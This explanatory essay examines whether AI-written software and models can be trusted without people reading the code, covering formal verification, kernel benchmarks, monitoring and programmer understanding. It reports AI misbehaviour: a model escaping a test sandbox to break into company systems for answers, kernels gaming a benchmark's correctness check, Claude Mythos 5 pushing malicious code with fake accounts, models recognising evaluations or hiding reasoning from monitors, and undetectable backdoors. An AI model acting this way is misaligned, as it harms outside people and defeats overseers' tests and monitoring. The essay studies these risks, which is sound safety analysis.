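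The isolation can fail, though. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from other systems. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the model exploited an unknown flaw in the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into production systems at the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They attribute this to the pursuit of a high score, but a component's author with worse motives could exploit the same kind of flaw.

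Permissions also can't stop a component from doing harm through its permitted output. A database engine has to return rows, so denying it network access doesn't prevent it from encoding a card number in the order of those rows. A small program that people have read could solve this by sorting the rows before anyone else sees them and releasing every answer after a fixed delay. The engine could still store and search the data by any method, but the order and timing of its answers would no longer carry information.

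Reading the code might not expose a hostile author either. Krentsel and colleagues cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that a compiler can insert malicious code that doesn't appear in the program's source. Someone who deliberately hides a fault in the source also has a good chance of getting it past a reviewer. For components that add, sort or answer database queries, a proof, strict permissions and a standardised output together probably protect better than reading the code.

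This works because there is essentially one right answer, which leaves the author little choice. Many components allow far more. A program that recommends investments or plans delivery routes could give any of thousands of acceptable answers, and a hostile author could make it consistently pick the ones that serve the author's own ends. Sorting the output wouldn't prevent this, and each recommendation might look reasonable on its own.

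## Does the proposal work for trained neural networks?

AI systems now help to build other AI systems, and people can specify some of the parts much more exactly than others. Kernels, small programs that do one piece of arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), are the easiest to specify. The trained model is the hardest, because it consists of billions of numbers that no programmer chose and that nobody can read the way people read code. A specification for a model would therefore have to compensate for the fact that nobody has ever understood how the model works.

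### Kernels, training procedures and models

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. If A and B are n-by-n tables of numbers, the entry in row i and column j of their product is

*c(i, j) = a(i, 1) × b(1, j) + a(i, 2) × b(2, j) + … + a(i, n) × b(n, j).*

A GPU rounds as it computes, so a kernel can't return exactly the number its formula gives. The specification therefore consists of the formula and an error tolerance. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares each AI-written kernel with a reference implementation to a precision of 0.00001.

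People can also check a product without trusting the kernel, using a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. They choose a random column v of 0s and 1s and compare A × (B × v) with C × v. If C is the product of A and B, the two results are equal, apart from rounding. Each test has at least an even chance of catching any error well above the rounding noise, so 20 tests miss such an error at most about once in a million times. For tables of 4,096 by 4,096, those 20 tests take under 2% of the arithmetic of the multiplication.

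A test with a tolerance can still accept a kernel that gives different results for the same request. With ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, (1 + 10^16) − 10^16 gives 0, while 1 + (10^16 − 10^16) gives 1, because the order of the steps affects the rounding. Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in batches, and some kernels split their sums differently when the batch changes. The numbers computed for a request can then depend slightly on what else is in the batch, and a small difference early in an answer can change the words that follow. Preventing this takes a requirement that, like secrecy, concerns two runs, and here their results must agree to the last bit. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, found violations in 19 of 83 AI-written kernels that other groups had released. When they added checks for this requirement to three kernel-writing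 agents, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

Training procedures are harder to specify. Each step may follow an exact rule, such as replacing every number w in the model with

*w − (step size) × (rate at which the error grows with w).*

A verifier could in principle prove that the code follows this rule. But people run a training procedure to get a model that does well on new data, and they can only measure that on samples. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes how an AI agent that optimises code for a score may improve an easily computed measure without improving the real objective, or while harming it. Two training procedures can also reach the same score and produce models that behave differently outside the sample.

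The specification for a general-purpose model is mostly prose. Anthropic's constitution, for example, sets out how Claude should act, but no machine can prove that a network conforms to it, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a particular answer does.

| Component | What a specification can state | Best evidence that it conforms | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication kernel | A formula and an error tolerance | A proof, or a cheap check of each answer | Speed, and rounding within the tolerance |
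| Training procedure | An update rule, and a target score | A proof for the rule, measurements for the score | How the trained model behaves outside the sample |
| General-purpose model | Principles in prose, and exact conditions on narrow points | Tests, and monitoring in use | Most of what it does |

### Sakana's kernels

Even a component with a clear specification needs sound evidence that it conforms. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write and improve kernels. The company claimed that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Lange and others called the collection of kernels "verified" in the original paper.

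Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited the memory of the program that tested them. Sakana apologised and confirmed that this had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, about the benchmark Sakana used, explains how such a trick can work. The test runs a reference implementation, runs the new kernel, and compares the two outputs. If the kernel does nothing, the test may read its output from the memory where the reference implementation has just left the right answer. The kernel then passes, and it is extremely fast because it computes nothing. The formula was a good specification, but the kernel did not conform to it and the test failed to detect this. An attempt to prove that the kernel's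 code conformed to the formula would have failed.

Other tasks in the benchmark had poor specifications. Some applied softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, and then averaged the results. That average is always 1/n, so a kernel could return 1/n without reading its input and be correct. In other tasks, the right answers were so close to 0 that a kernel could return 0 and be within the allowed error.

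In their follow-up paper, Lange and colleagues ran a later version of the system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks. Its average speed-up was 3.13 times across all the tasks and 1.49 times without the exploitable ones. Some of the kernels that exploited the benchmark had seemed 50 to 120 times as fast. So the system did speed up real work, but by much less than one would think from the raw scores.

A kernel's speed can be checked against the hardware's limit without reading its code or proving anything about it. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion such operations a second. If a kernel seems to finish in under 0.138 milliseconds, it must be cheating, or the timer is wrong. A kernel that cheats but takes longer than that would pass this check, and the lab still recommends careful inspection of any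 output with a high score. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) inspected kernels from Sakana's archive before using them for comparison. For each of 59 problems, it reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct and moved on to the next if that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch.

### Drexler's case for opaque components

There is no formula to test a trained model against. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can still know a good deal about what an opaque model will do, because they control what surrounds it. Drexler calls this "functional transparency", which depends on limits at the model's boundaries.

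A component's information, resources and task all limit what it can do. If it never receives some fact, in training or in use, it can't act on that fact or pass it on, however strangely it encodes its messages. If operators erase its memory after each job, it can't accumulate knowledge from one job to the next, and tight limits on time and model size leave little room for unrelated activity. Unneeded abilities also use resources, so training that rewards one bounded task and penalises waste should remove them. Drexler concludes that abilities far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", and gives the example of a translation system that can't guide a vehicle.

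The claim about information is close to a logical truth, but it is hard to apply to a model that has learned from much of the internet, since very little is missing from its training. The claim about abilities is false for general-purpose models. The same Claude that can translate a letter also wrote 180 million lines of machine-checked proofs. But Drexler's reasoning applies only when developers optimise each system for a bounded task. Developers now train one model to do many things and sell it for thousands of uses, so its spare abilities add almost nothing to what a translation customer pays. A small network trained only to translate may still be unable to steer a car.

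Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and conceded part of this. He had expected specialised systems, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many different services. He also called the news about language models "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many kinds of person could readily act out a dangerous one. But he still considered functional transparency consistent with how people used the models, since prompts and further training can focus a general model on one role. This is a weaker claim than the original, because a model focused on translation keeps its other abilities, and something in a document it translates might bring them out.

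A bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour either. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports no real-world harm.

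The incident is evidence against relying on the task alone, but it supports Drexler's advice about boundaries, because the model would have had much more trouble reaching anyone without internet access. AISI concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Boundaries can also fail, as they did when the OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox.

In a more recent synthesis, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler puts less weight on what any single component can do and argues that trust should come from how people arrange the components. Several models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and each model that carries out a plan has limited authority. No component has to be reliable by itself, and no model needs a full specification. Companies get dependable work from fallible employees in a similar way. The arrangement depends on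 critics catching the proposers' mistakes, but models with similar training may share blind spots. Drexler suggests diverse training and adversarial roles, which is sensible, but he gives no measurements of how well they work.

### What verifiers can prove about a network

Researchers can prove some exact statements about neural networks. The one they have studied most is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the answer the same. For a network f, an input x made up of several numbers, and a small distance ε, it requires that

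*for every x′ in which each number differs from its counterpart in x by at most ε: f(x′) = f(x).*

A tiny network shows how a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once. It takes two numbers, computes h = 2x₁ − x₂, replaces h with 0 if it is negative, and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. For the input (1, 1), h is 1, so the answer is "yes". If each number can vary by up to 0.1, then 2x₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and x₂ between 0.9 and 1.1, so h lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Every value in that range is above 0.5, which proves the network robust at this distance. At a distance of 0.2, the range for h is 0.4 to 1.6, so the proof fails. Here the network is in fact not robust, because the input (0.8, 1.2) gives 0.4 and the answer "no".

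In larger networks the ranges widen at every layer until they are too wide to prove robustness, even when the network is robust. Verifiers then split the problem into cases according to which internal values are negative. A network with 300 internal values has up to 2^300 cases, and much of the research has gone into ruling out most of them quickly.

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) managed this for experimental networks of that size, which advise drones on how to avoid collisions. The proposal worked as intended on these trained networks. Each has only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so people could state real safety rules. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

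Nobody can write a similar rule for photographs, because "contains a pedestrian" has no known definition in terms of pixels. Researchers use local robustness as a substitute, meaning that small changes to a photograph don't change the network's answer. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) classified many noisy copies of each photograph and took the most common answer, which gives a guarantee with high statistical confidence. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their answer was both correct and guaranteed for 71% of the images. But the guarantee covers only small changes. The largest permitted change, spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, would move each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

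Local robustness is also a very weak specification. A network that gives the same answer to every input satisfies it perfectly, and one that gives the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood is still robust there. Verification covers only the neighbourhoods of inputs that someone has checked, while users mostly send new inputs. For language, local robustness is the wrong requirement, since "delete the files" and "don't delete the files" differ by one word but should lead to opposite actions. Even if a verifier were fast enough for the largest language models, someone would still have to define "behaves well".

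### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more ambitious way to use proof. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect what happens outside it. A safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on probability instead of a certainty:

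*in the world model, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is at most δ.*

If an AI system balanced an electricity grid, for example, the world model would describe how the grid's frequency responds when power stations speed up or slow down. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier would have to show that the frequency stays in this range for every level of demand that the world model allows.

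A general-purpose model could design a small controller and prove things about it, so the proof doesn't have to be about a large neural network. Similarly, an AI system that writes code can provide a proof with the code. People would then not need to trust or understand the general-purpose model. This is the most promising part of the proposal, because the proof would be about a component that people may be able to specify instead of one that nobody can.

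Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Engineers can prove that a program never divides by zero because the program is a formal object. To prove that a new molecule will not harm anyone, they would need an accurate enough model of the human body, and no such model exists. They would also need precise data about the starting conditions, which are often impossible to measure. Dickson doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, since an AI that could model the world that well would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

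Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. If nobody knows how much electricity people will use tomorrow, the model can allow any amount within wide limits, and the proof must cover every amount in that range. Operators can also watch for events that the model rules out and switch to a simple backup when one occurs. This approach works when the dangerous outcomes involve physical quantities with known limits and a safe backup exists. It does little for a neural network that gives medical advice or negotiates a contract, because the possible harms depend on what people believe and do next. A cautious world model would have to allow almost any human behaviour, so hardly anything could be proved about the network's safety.

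The proof projects of 2026 seem to weaken Dickson's objections about the effort verification takes, but not the ones about the world model. AI systems can now write enormous proofs, and Drexler expects in his synthesis that they will increasingly deliver code and proofs together. Yet the successes described so far, such as libsignal and the 239 fuzz tests, concern programs that run on a processor with an exact published design. Dalrymple's proposal therefore looks practical now for software and perhaps for some well-understood machines, but remains mostly a research programme for AI systems that deal with people.

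### Models that recognise tests

Without a proof, the evidence about a general-purpose model comes mostly from tests at its interface. Even under ideal conditions, these tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model handles 10,000 independent, representative test cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that would still allow up to 30,000 failures.

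The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. An ordinary program can cheat a test too, as Sakana's kernels did, but a general-purpose model can often infer from the situation itself that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real cases, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then observe a failure rate of

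*p × (1 − r).*

If r is 96%, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 real cases will seem to misbehave once in 25,000.

That percentage comes from AISI's tests of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, done before its release and published in December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, reports that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. The model may have considered this without concluding that it was being evaluated, or without behaving differently, so the formula gives a bad case rather than an estimate. The same article describes Google's Gemini 4 Argon writing in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

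There is some evidence that recognising a test affects what models do. Anthropic examined its models' internal states during automated audits, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the results. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

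Claude's constitution covers the problem with a requirement that Claude behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. This is another requirement about pairs of runs, one in which the model believes it is in a test and one in which it doesn't. Testers can easily produce the first kind. For the second, they need either records of real work or tests that the model can't tell from real work, and such tests get harder to build as models improve.

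The uncertainty already affects how experts interpret results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 did in the incident described above, but disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to real use if training explains it, but not if awareness of being evaluated does. The test scores are consistent with both explanations.

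One response is to rely less on tests and watch models while they work. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is also getting harder, because several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

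### Backdoors that no test can find

A model might also contain a trigger that someone planted on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing can't be relied on to find one. Whoever trains a classifier can add a hidden trigger that lets them change the answer to almost any input at will. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only send inputs and observe outputs has no realistic chance of finding a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the unaltered one.

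For some simple kinds of network, they proved the stronger result that even an inspector who has every number in the network and all the training data can't feasibly tell whether it contains a backdoor. So reading the implementation would not help there either. The theorem also rules out a fast verifier that approves the honest networks and rejects the altered ones, because an inspector could use it to tell them apart.

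The result shows that such backdoors are possible, but it isn't evidence that any company's model has one. The stronger version covers particular training methods, and nobody has proved it for today's large language models. A buyer could still defend against backdoors by training the network or supervising the training closely enough to know that nobody tampered with it. The trainer could also supply a proof with the network, since the theorem concerns inspectors who have only the network. That proof would again require a formal statement of what the network must do, which exists for a collision-avoidance system with five inputs but not for a general-purpose model.

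## What is lost when nobody knows how a component works?

If a component has a faithful specification and a sound proof that its code conforms to it, nobody needs to read the code to find out whether it does its job. But by writing and reading code, programmers also learn why it is built the way it is, and they use that knowledge when something breaks or has to change.

### Naur's theory

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs. By "theory" he meant knowledge that lets people explain and justify what they do, and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows how each part relates to the outside world, why it is there, and where a new feature would fit.

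Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 30 days because its bank charges a fee to reverse older payments. The shop also waits 30 days before paying its suppliers, so that it never pays for goods that customers send back. If the shop moves to a bank that charges the fee only after 45 days and extends its refunds to match, the programmer who wrote the refund code knows that the wait before paying suppliers has to change too. A specification can state both periods exactly without recording that one depends on the other.

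Naur thought that people get the theory of a program mostly by building it, and that documents could never hold all of it. His main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group had to extend for a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Yet in several of its main proposals, it ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. This is only an anecdote, but it counts against code review as well as against unread code, because the second group could read the code.

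Naur called a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up. A dead program may still run and give useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. By that standard, code that an AI system wrote and nobody read is dead from the start, unless the AI system can supply the theory when someone needs it.

Much of the theory is about the specification, though. Someone who had written the shop's specification would know why both numbers are 30 even without seeing the code, while someone who had only approved an AI-written specification might not. Naur's argument therefore supports having people write specifications at least as much as having them read code.

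### Proofs as messages

The other classic paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), is about confidence in proofs and programs. In it, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have heard the proof, put it into their own words, generalised it and used the result. Almost nobody writes out every logical step. The law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, has more than fifty proofs, and each has made it more believable. Mathematicians also find mistakes in each other's proofs. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

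A proof that a program is correct gets no such attention, because it is long and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", which the programmer can only take on faith.

They were wrong about confidence. A proof checker would have rejected Kempe's proof without waiting eleven years for Heawood to find the flaw, which is why Kleppmann doesn't mind if the author of a proof is unreliable. A much larger example came in November 2026, when an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, notes that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that the Lean community certified it as correct although no human yet understood how it works. Mathematicians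 accepted the proof even though nobody had put it into their own words.

The social process still applies, but now mostly to the checker and the theorem statement. Thousands of people use Lean, and some look for bugs in its checker. A new component's specification gets much less attention. It may have one reader, whereas people have been reading the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

The 1979 paper is more convincing as an argument about understanding. It quotes the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that "a good proof is one that makes us wiser". Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) likewise argue that proofs have several roles in mathematics besides justifying theorems. A proof that nobody understands can show that a theorem is true without giving anyone ideas for further theorems.

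In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) argues for verification because people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write and need some other assurance that those programs are correct. According to Aktagon's summary (2026), Gavran goes through six arguments from the 1979 paper. He accepts that proofs in mathematics are social but doesn't see this as a reason to give up verification. He also accepts that turning an informal request into a formal specification can lose something. He thinks the paper's best point is that reliability also takes peer review, reuse of proven designs and several layers of defence. He considers its claim that full automation is out of reach badly outdated.

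Gavran rejects the argument that a "VERIFIED" stamp would harm programmers' understanding, leaving them unable to modify their programs and less inclined to invest in other defences. He thinks it assumes the worst about both the tools and the engineers. His answer is fair for engineers who use proofs alongside their other practices. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport similarly accuses De Millo and colleagues of attacking a view of verification that only its most naive proponents held. But a policy of never reading the code comes close to that view, so the worry about understanding is worth testing.

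### When something breaks

If a component breaks its specification despite a proof, the fault must be in the trusted base, and investigators can use the list of assumptions behind the proof to decide where to look. Finding the fault is harder when every component meets its specification and the system still fails. In April 2026, the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO lost $292 million. According to the verification firm Runtime Verification, every audited component on the blockchain had performed as specified, and the attackers got in through the operational systems around them. More knowledge of the audited code would not have prevented this. Assurance about that code helps an investigation because it lets people look elsewhere sooner.

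But sometimes the cause is something the specification leaves open, like the slow fallback in the AI-written database engine that Neumann examined. Someone then has to read code they have never seen. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much of a handicap this is. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted four or five bugs in each method, using a prepared solution for the third. The participants, who had not known about this test, had to find the bugs without running the code.

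| | Wrote the code | Produced it with AI | Had read only the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of reported bugs that were not bugs | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The last column is closest to the proposal, since the people in it knew what the code should do but not how it did it. They took 2.7 times as long per bug as people who had written the code. The difference between the first two columns is much smaller and only just statistically significant.

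For code this short, not knowing how it works adds little time to debugging. Using AI cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 14 and a half, and searching for bugs later took only half a minute longer. People who started with no knowledge of the code took about two extra minutes and also missed more bugs. A company might reasonably leave such methods unread until one fails.

The loss is probably greater for real components. Several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. The planted bugs also contradicted the description, whereas there is no description of the right behaviour for a failure that nobody foresaw. The unseen code was ordinary Java, which is far easier to follow than the output of Fiat-Crypto.

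On the other hand, programmers forget the code they write. Participants said they had found 59% of the bugs in their own code by remembering the original. That advantage must shrink over months, and a company loses it when the author leaves. Most programmers already spend much of their time on code that somebody else wrote.

### When the requirements change

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could change code that an AI agent had written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols per turn on a 5-by-5 board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code, then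 had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

The agent users built better games in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They were only slightly better at adding the new features, and that was because they started with code that worked. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse than the others.

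Reviewing the agent's work only partly preserved the students' understanding. The seven who approved its changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes by sending the next prompt, but both groups averaged less than the students who wrote their own code. The groups were small and self-selected, but the pattern fits Naur's compiler story. Much of the understanding was already lost when the AI system wrote the code, so a company that then stops reading the code causes only part of the total loss.

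The students had to make their changes without an agent, which nobody would have to do under the proposal. A person would edit the specification, and an AI system would write a new implementation and prove it correct, much as Farchi had ChatGPT rewrite the bank simulation. If that works, nobody needs to know how the old code was organised. Naur himself advised a new team to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh instead of trying to revive it. But he expected the team to build a theory as they worked, which no team does when an AI system regenerates the code.

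A specification used to regenerate a component has to include any behavior of the old version that users rely on. It also has to cover anything else the old version left behind, such as saved data. For example, a new banking program must be able to open the account records that the old one saved, so the format of those records can no longer be a hidden detail of the kind Parnas had in mind. Each new implementation has to keep the format or convert the records.

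Somebody must also know which parts of the specification to change. In the refund example, if a person edits only the customers' deadline, the new program will pay suppliers 15 days too early. Neither the proof nor the new code will reveal the mistake, because both follow the edited specification. A good remedy is for the specification to define the suppliers' payment date as the refund deadline instead of writing 30 twice, but someone must first understand that the two are connected.

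No studies seem to compare regenerating a component with editing it. The SWE-PROOF experiments provide some evidence on a less drastic option, having an AI system edit code it did not write. Claude's patches passed both the tests and the audit for more than half of the issues, so an AI system can often do without whatever the original programmers knew. But those were mostly small fixes to projects that people had maintained well for years. Naur worried that a program would slowly decay over many changes by people who don't know its theory, and experiments on single fixes can't detect that.

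### Noticing a mistake in the specification

Writing code requires decisions that the specification left out. A programmer who implements "refund any order within 30 days" has to decide whether the 30 days start when the customer pays or when the parcel arrives. A good programmer will ask, and the answer makes the specification more precise. An AI system may pick one without asking, and the choice will go unnoticed if nobody reads the code.

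Formal specification restores some of this. Tolmach and Klaus write that formalising a program forces both people and models to reason explicitly about its behaviour and assumptions, which is partly why it finds so many bugs. People benefit in this way only if they take part. If an AI system does the formalising too, it should at least have to report each choice that the request left open, with an example of how the outcomes differ. Without reading any code, a person can answer "Should a customer get a refund if they paid on day 1, received the item on day 20 and returned it on day 35?" This works only if the AI system recognises that it made a choice, and if the list is short enough that people don't start approving everything.

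*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while the human checks the question. Miranda suspects that deciding what to ask is the part people can't outsource. This division of labour is sensible, but people often work out what to ask by first trying to answer the wrong question. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said their programming mistakes had taught them where to look for bugs later.

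### Ideas and skills

People also pick up ideas from code and proofs and use them elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues give the example of forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in 1964 to prove a theorem in set theory. Hardly anyone understood it at first, but others restated it in more familiar terms and generalised it, and by 1979 graduate students routinely studied it. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain something just as useful, but people can't apply it to other problems until someone, human or machine, extracts it.

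Most components contain no new ideas, so this loss is close to nothing for them. A company could read only the implementations that perform surprisingly well. That would also catch cheats such as the database that didn't store its data.

Losing skill is a more serious concern, because the people who write the next specification need to know what tends to go wrong. They learned this largely by working on code, where they met problems such as empty lists, numbers that wrap around and passwords that leak through timing. Oertel and colleagues summarise an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz about the library, especially if they had the AI write the code. In the web game study, novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so a manager could not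 tell the two groups apart by their finished work alone.

Not every study finds a decline. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) compared participants' work on an existing code base with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They performed better with Copilot and understood the code about equally well either way. Those who understood more looked back at their newly written code 4.7 times as often as the rest. The study had only 15 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

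All these experiments cover a session or so of work, mostly by students, with older or smaller models than companies use now. They can't show what happens to someone who hasn't written code for five years, and they don't show that coding skill carries over to specifications. More experienced people read specifications more accurately in Vinter's experiments, but not in the study by Kaufman and colleagues. If Vinter's result is the better guide, companies should give specification writers regular practice at implementing some of their specifications by hand, even though the companies no longer need that code.

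### Asking an AI to explain the code

The other main reply is that nobody has to know the code in advance if an AI system can explain it on request. Programmers already use AI this way. *Echoes of AI* (2025) cites a survey at IBM in which users of the company's coding assistant relied on it more to understand code than to write it.

The measured benefits of AI help in understanding code are disappointing so far. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) gave people pieces of code to understand, with or without AI help, and then a four-question quiz. The average score was 3.22 with AI and 3.23 without. People with AI were also 11.2% slower on a reaction test that measures mental workload, and they remained slower during the quiz, when they no longer had the AI. Scores were high in both groups, so the code may have been too easy for help to matter. A large, heavily optimised component would be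 a fairer test.

In the web game study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, the lowest of four groups sorted by how they used the agent. Their background scores were slightly higher than the other groups', so weaker skills don't obviously explain the result, but with only six people it may well be chance. Students who translated the task into technical terms before prompting averaged 74%, which again suggests that people understand code better when they have done some of the work.

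An explanation can replace knowledge of the code only if it is right and the person who asked can tell that it is. This is feasible for questions about what the code does. If the explanation is that a query became slow because someone deleted a row, an engineer can put the row back and time the query again. The AI system can also state a general claim as a theorem and prove it, as in Hickey's certificates.

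Answers about why the code was written a certain way are harder to check. An AI system that reads the code a year later can suggest a plausible reason for an odd-looking step, but the real reason may have been a temporary feature of some benchmark, and running the code won't show whether the suggested reason is right. Agents could record their reasons as they work, but if the notes are as long as those of the xv6 agents, people would need an AI system to search them and would still have to think to ask about the step.

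Explanation on demand also has to work during a failure. If an outage takes down the AI service too, engineers will have to read unfamiliar code without help, at the rates in the table or worse. The AI system may also be unable to solve the problem. Six participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues described repeatedly feeding error messages back to a model without getting working code or a better grasp of the problem. Newer models get stuck less often, but the failures that remain will tend to be the hardest, and the people who have to fix them will have had little practice. For components that must be back in service within minutes, it would be safer to keep a simple, slower implementation that someone on the team has read and can switch to.
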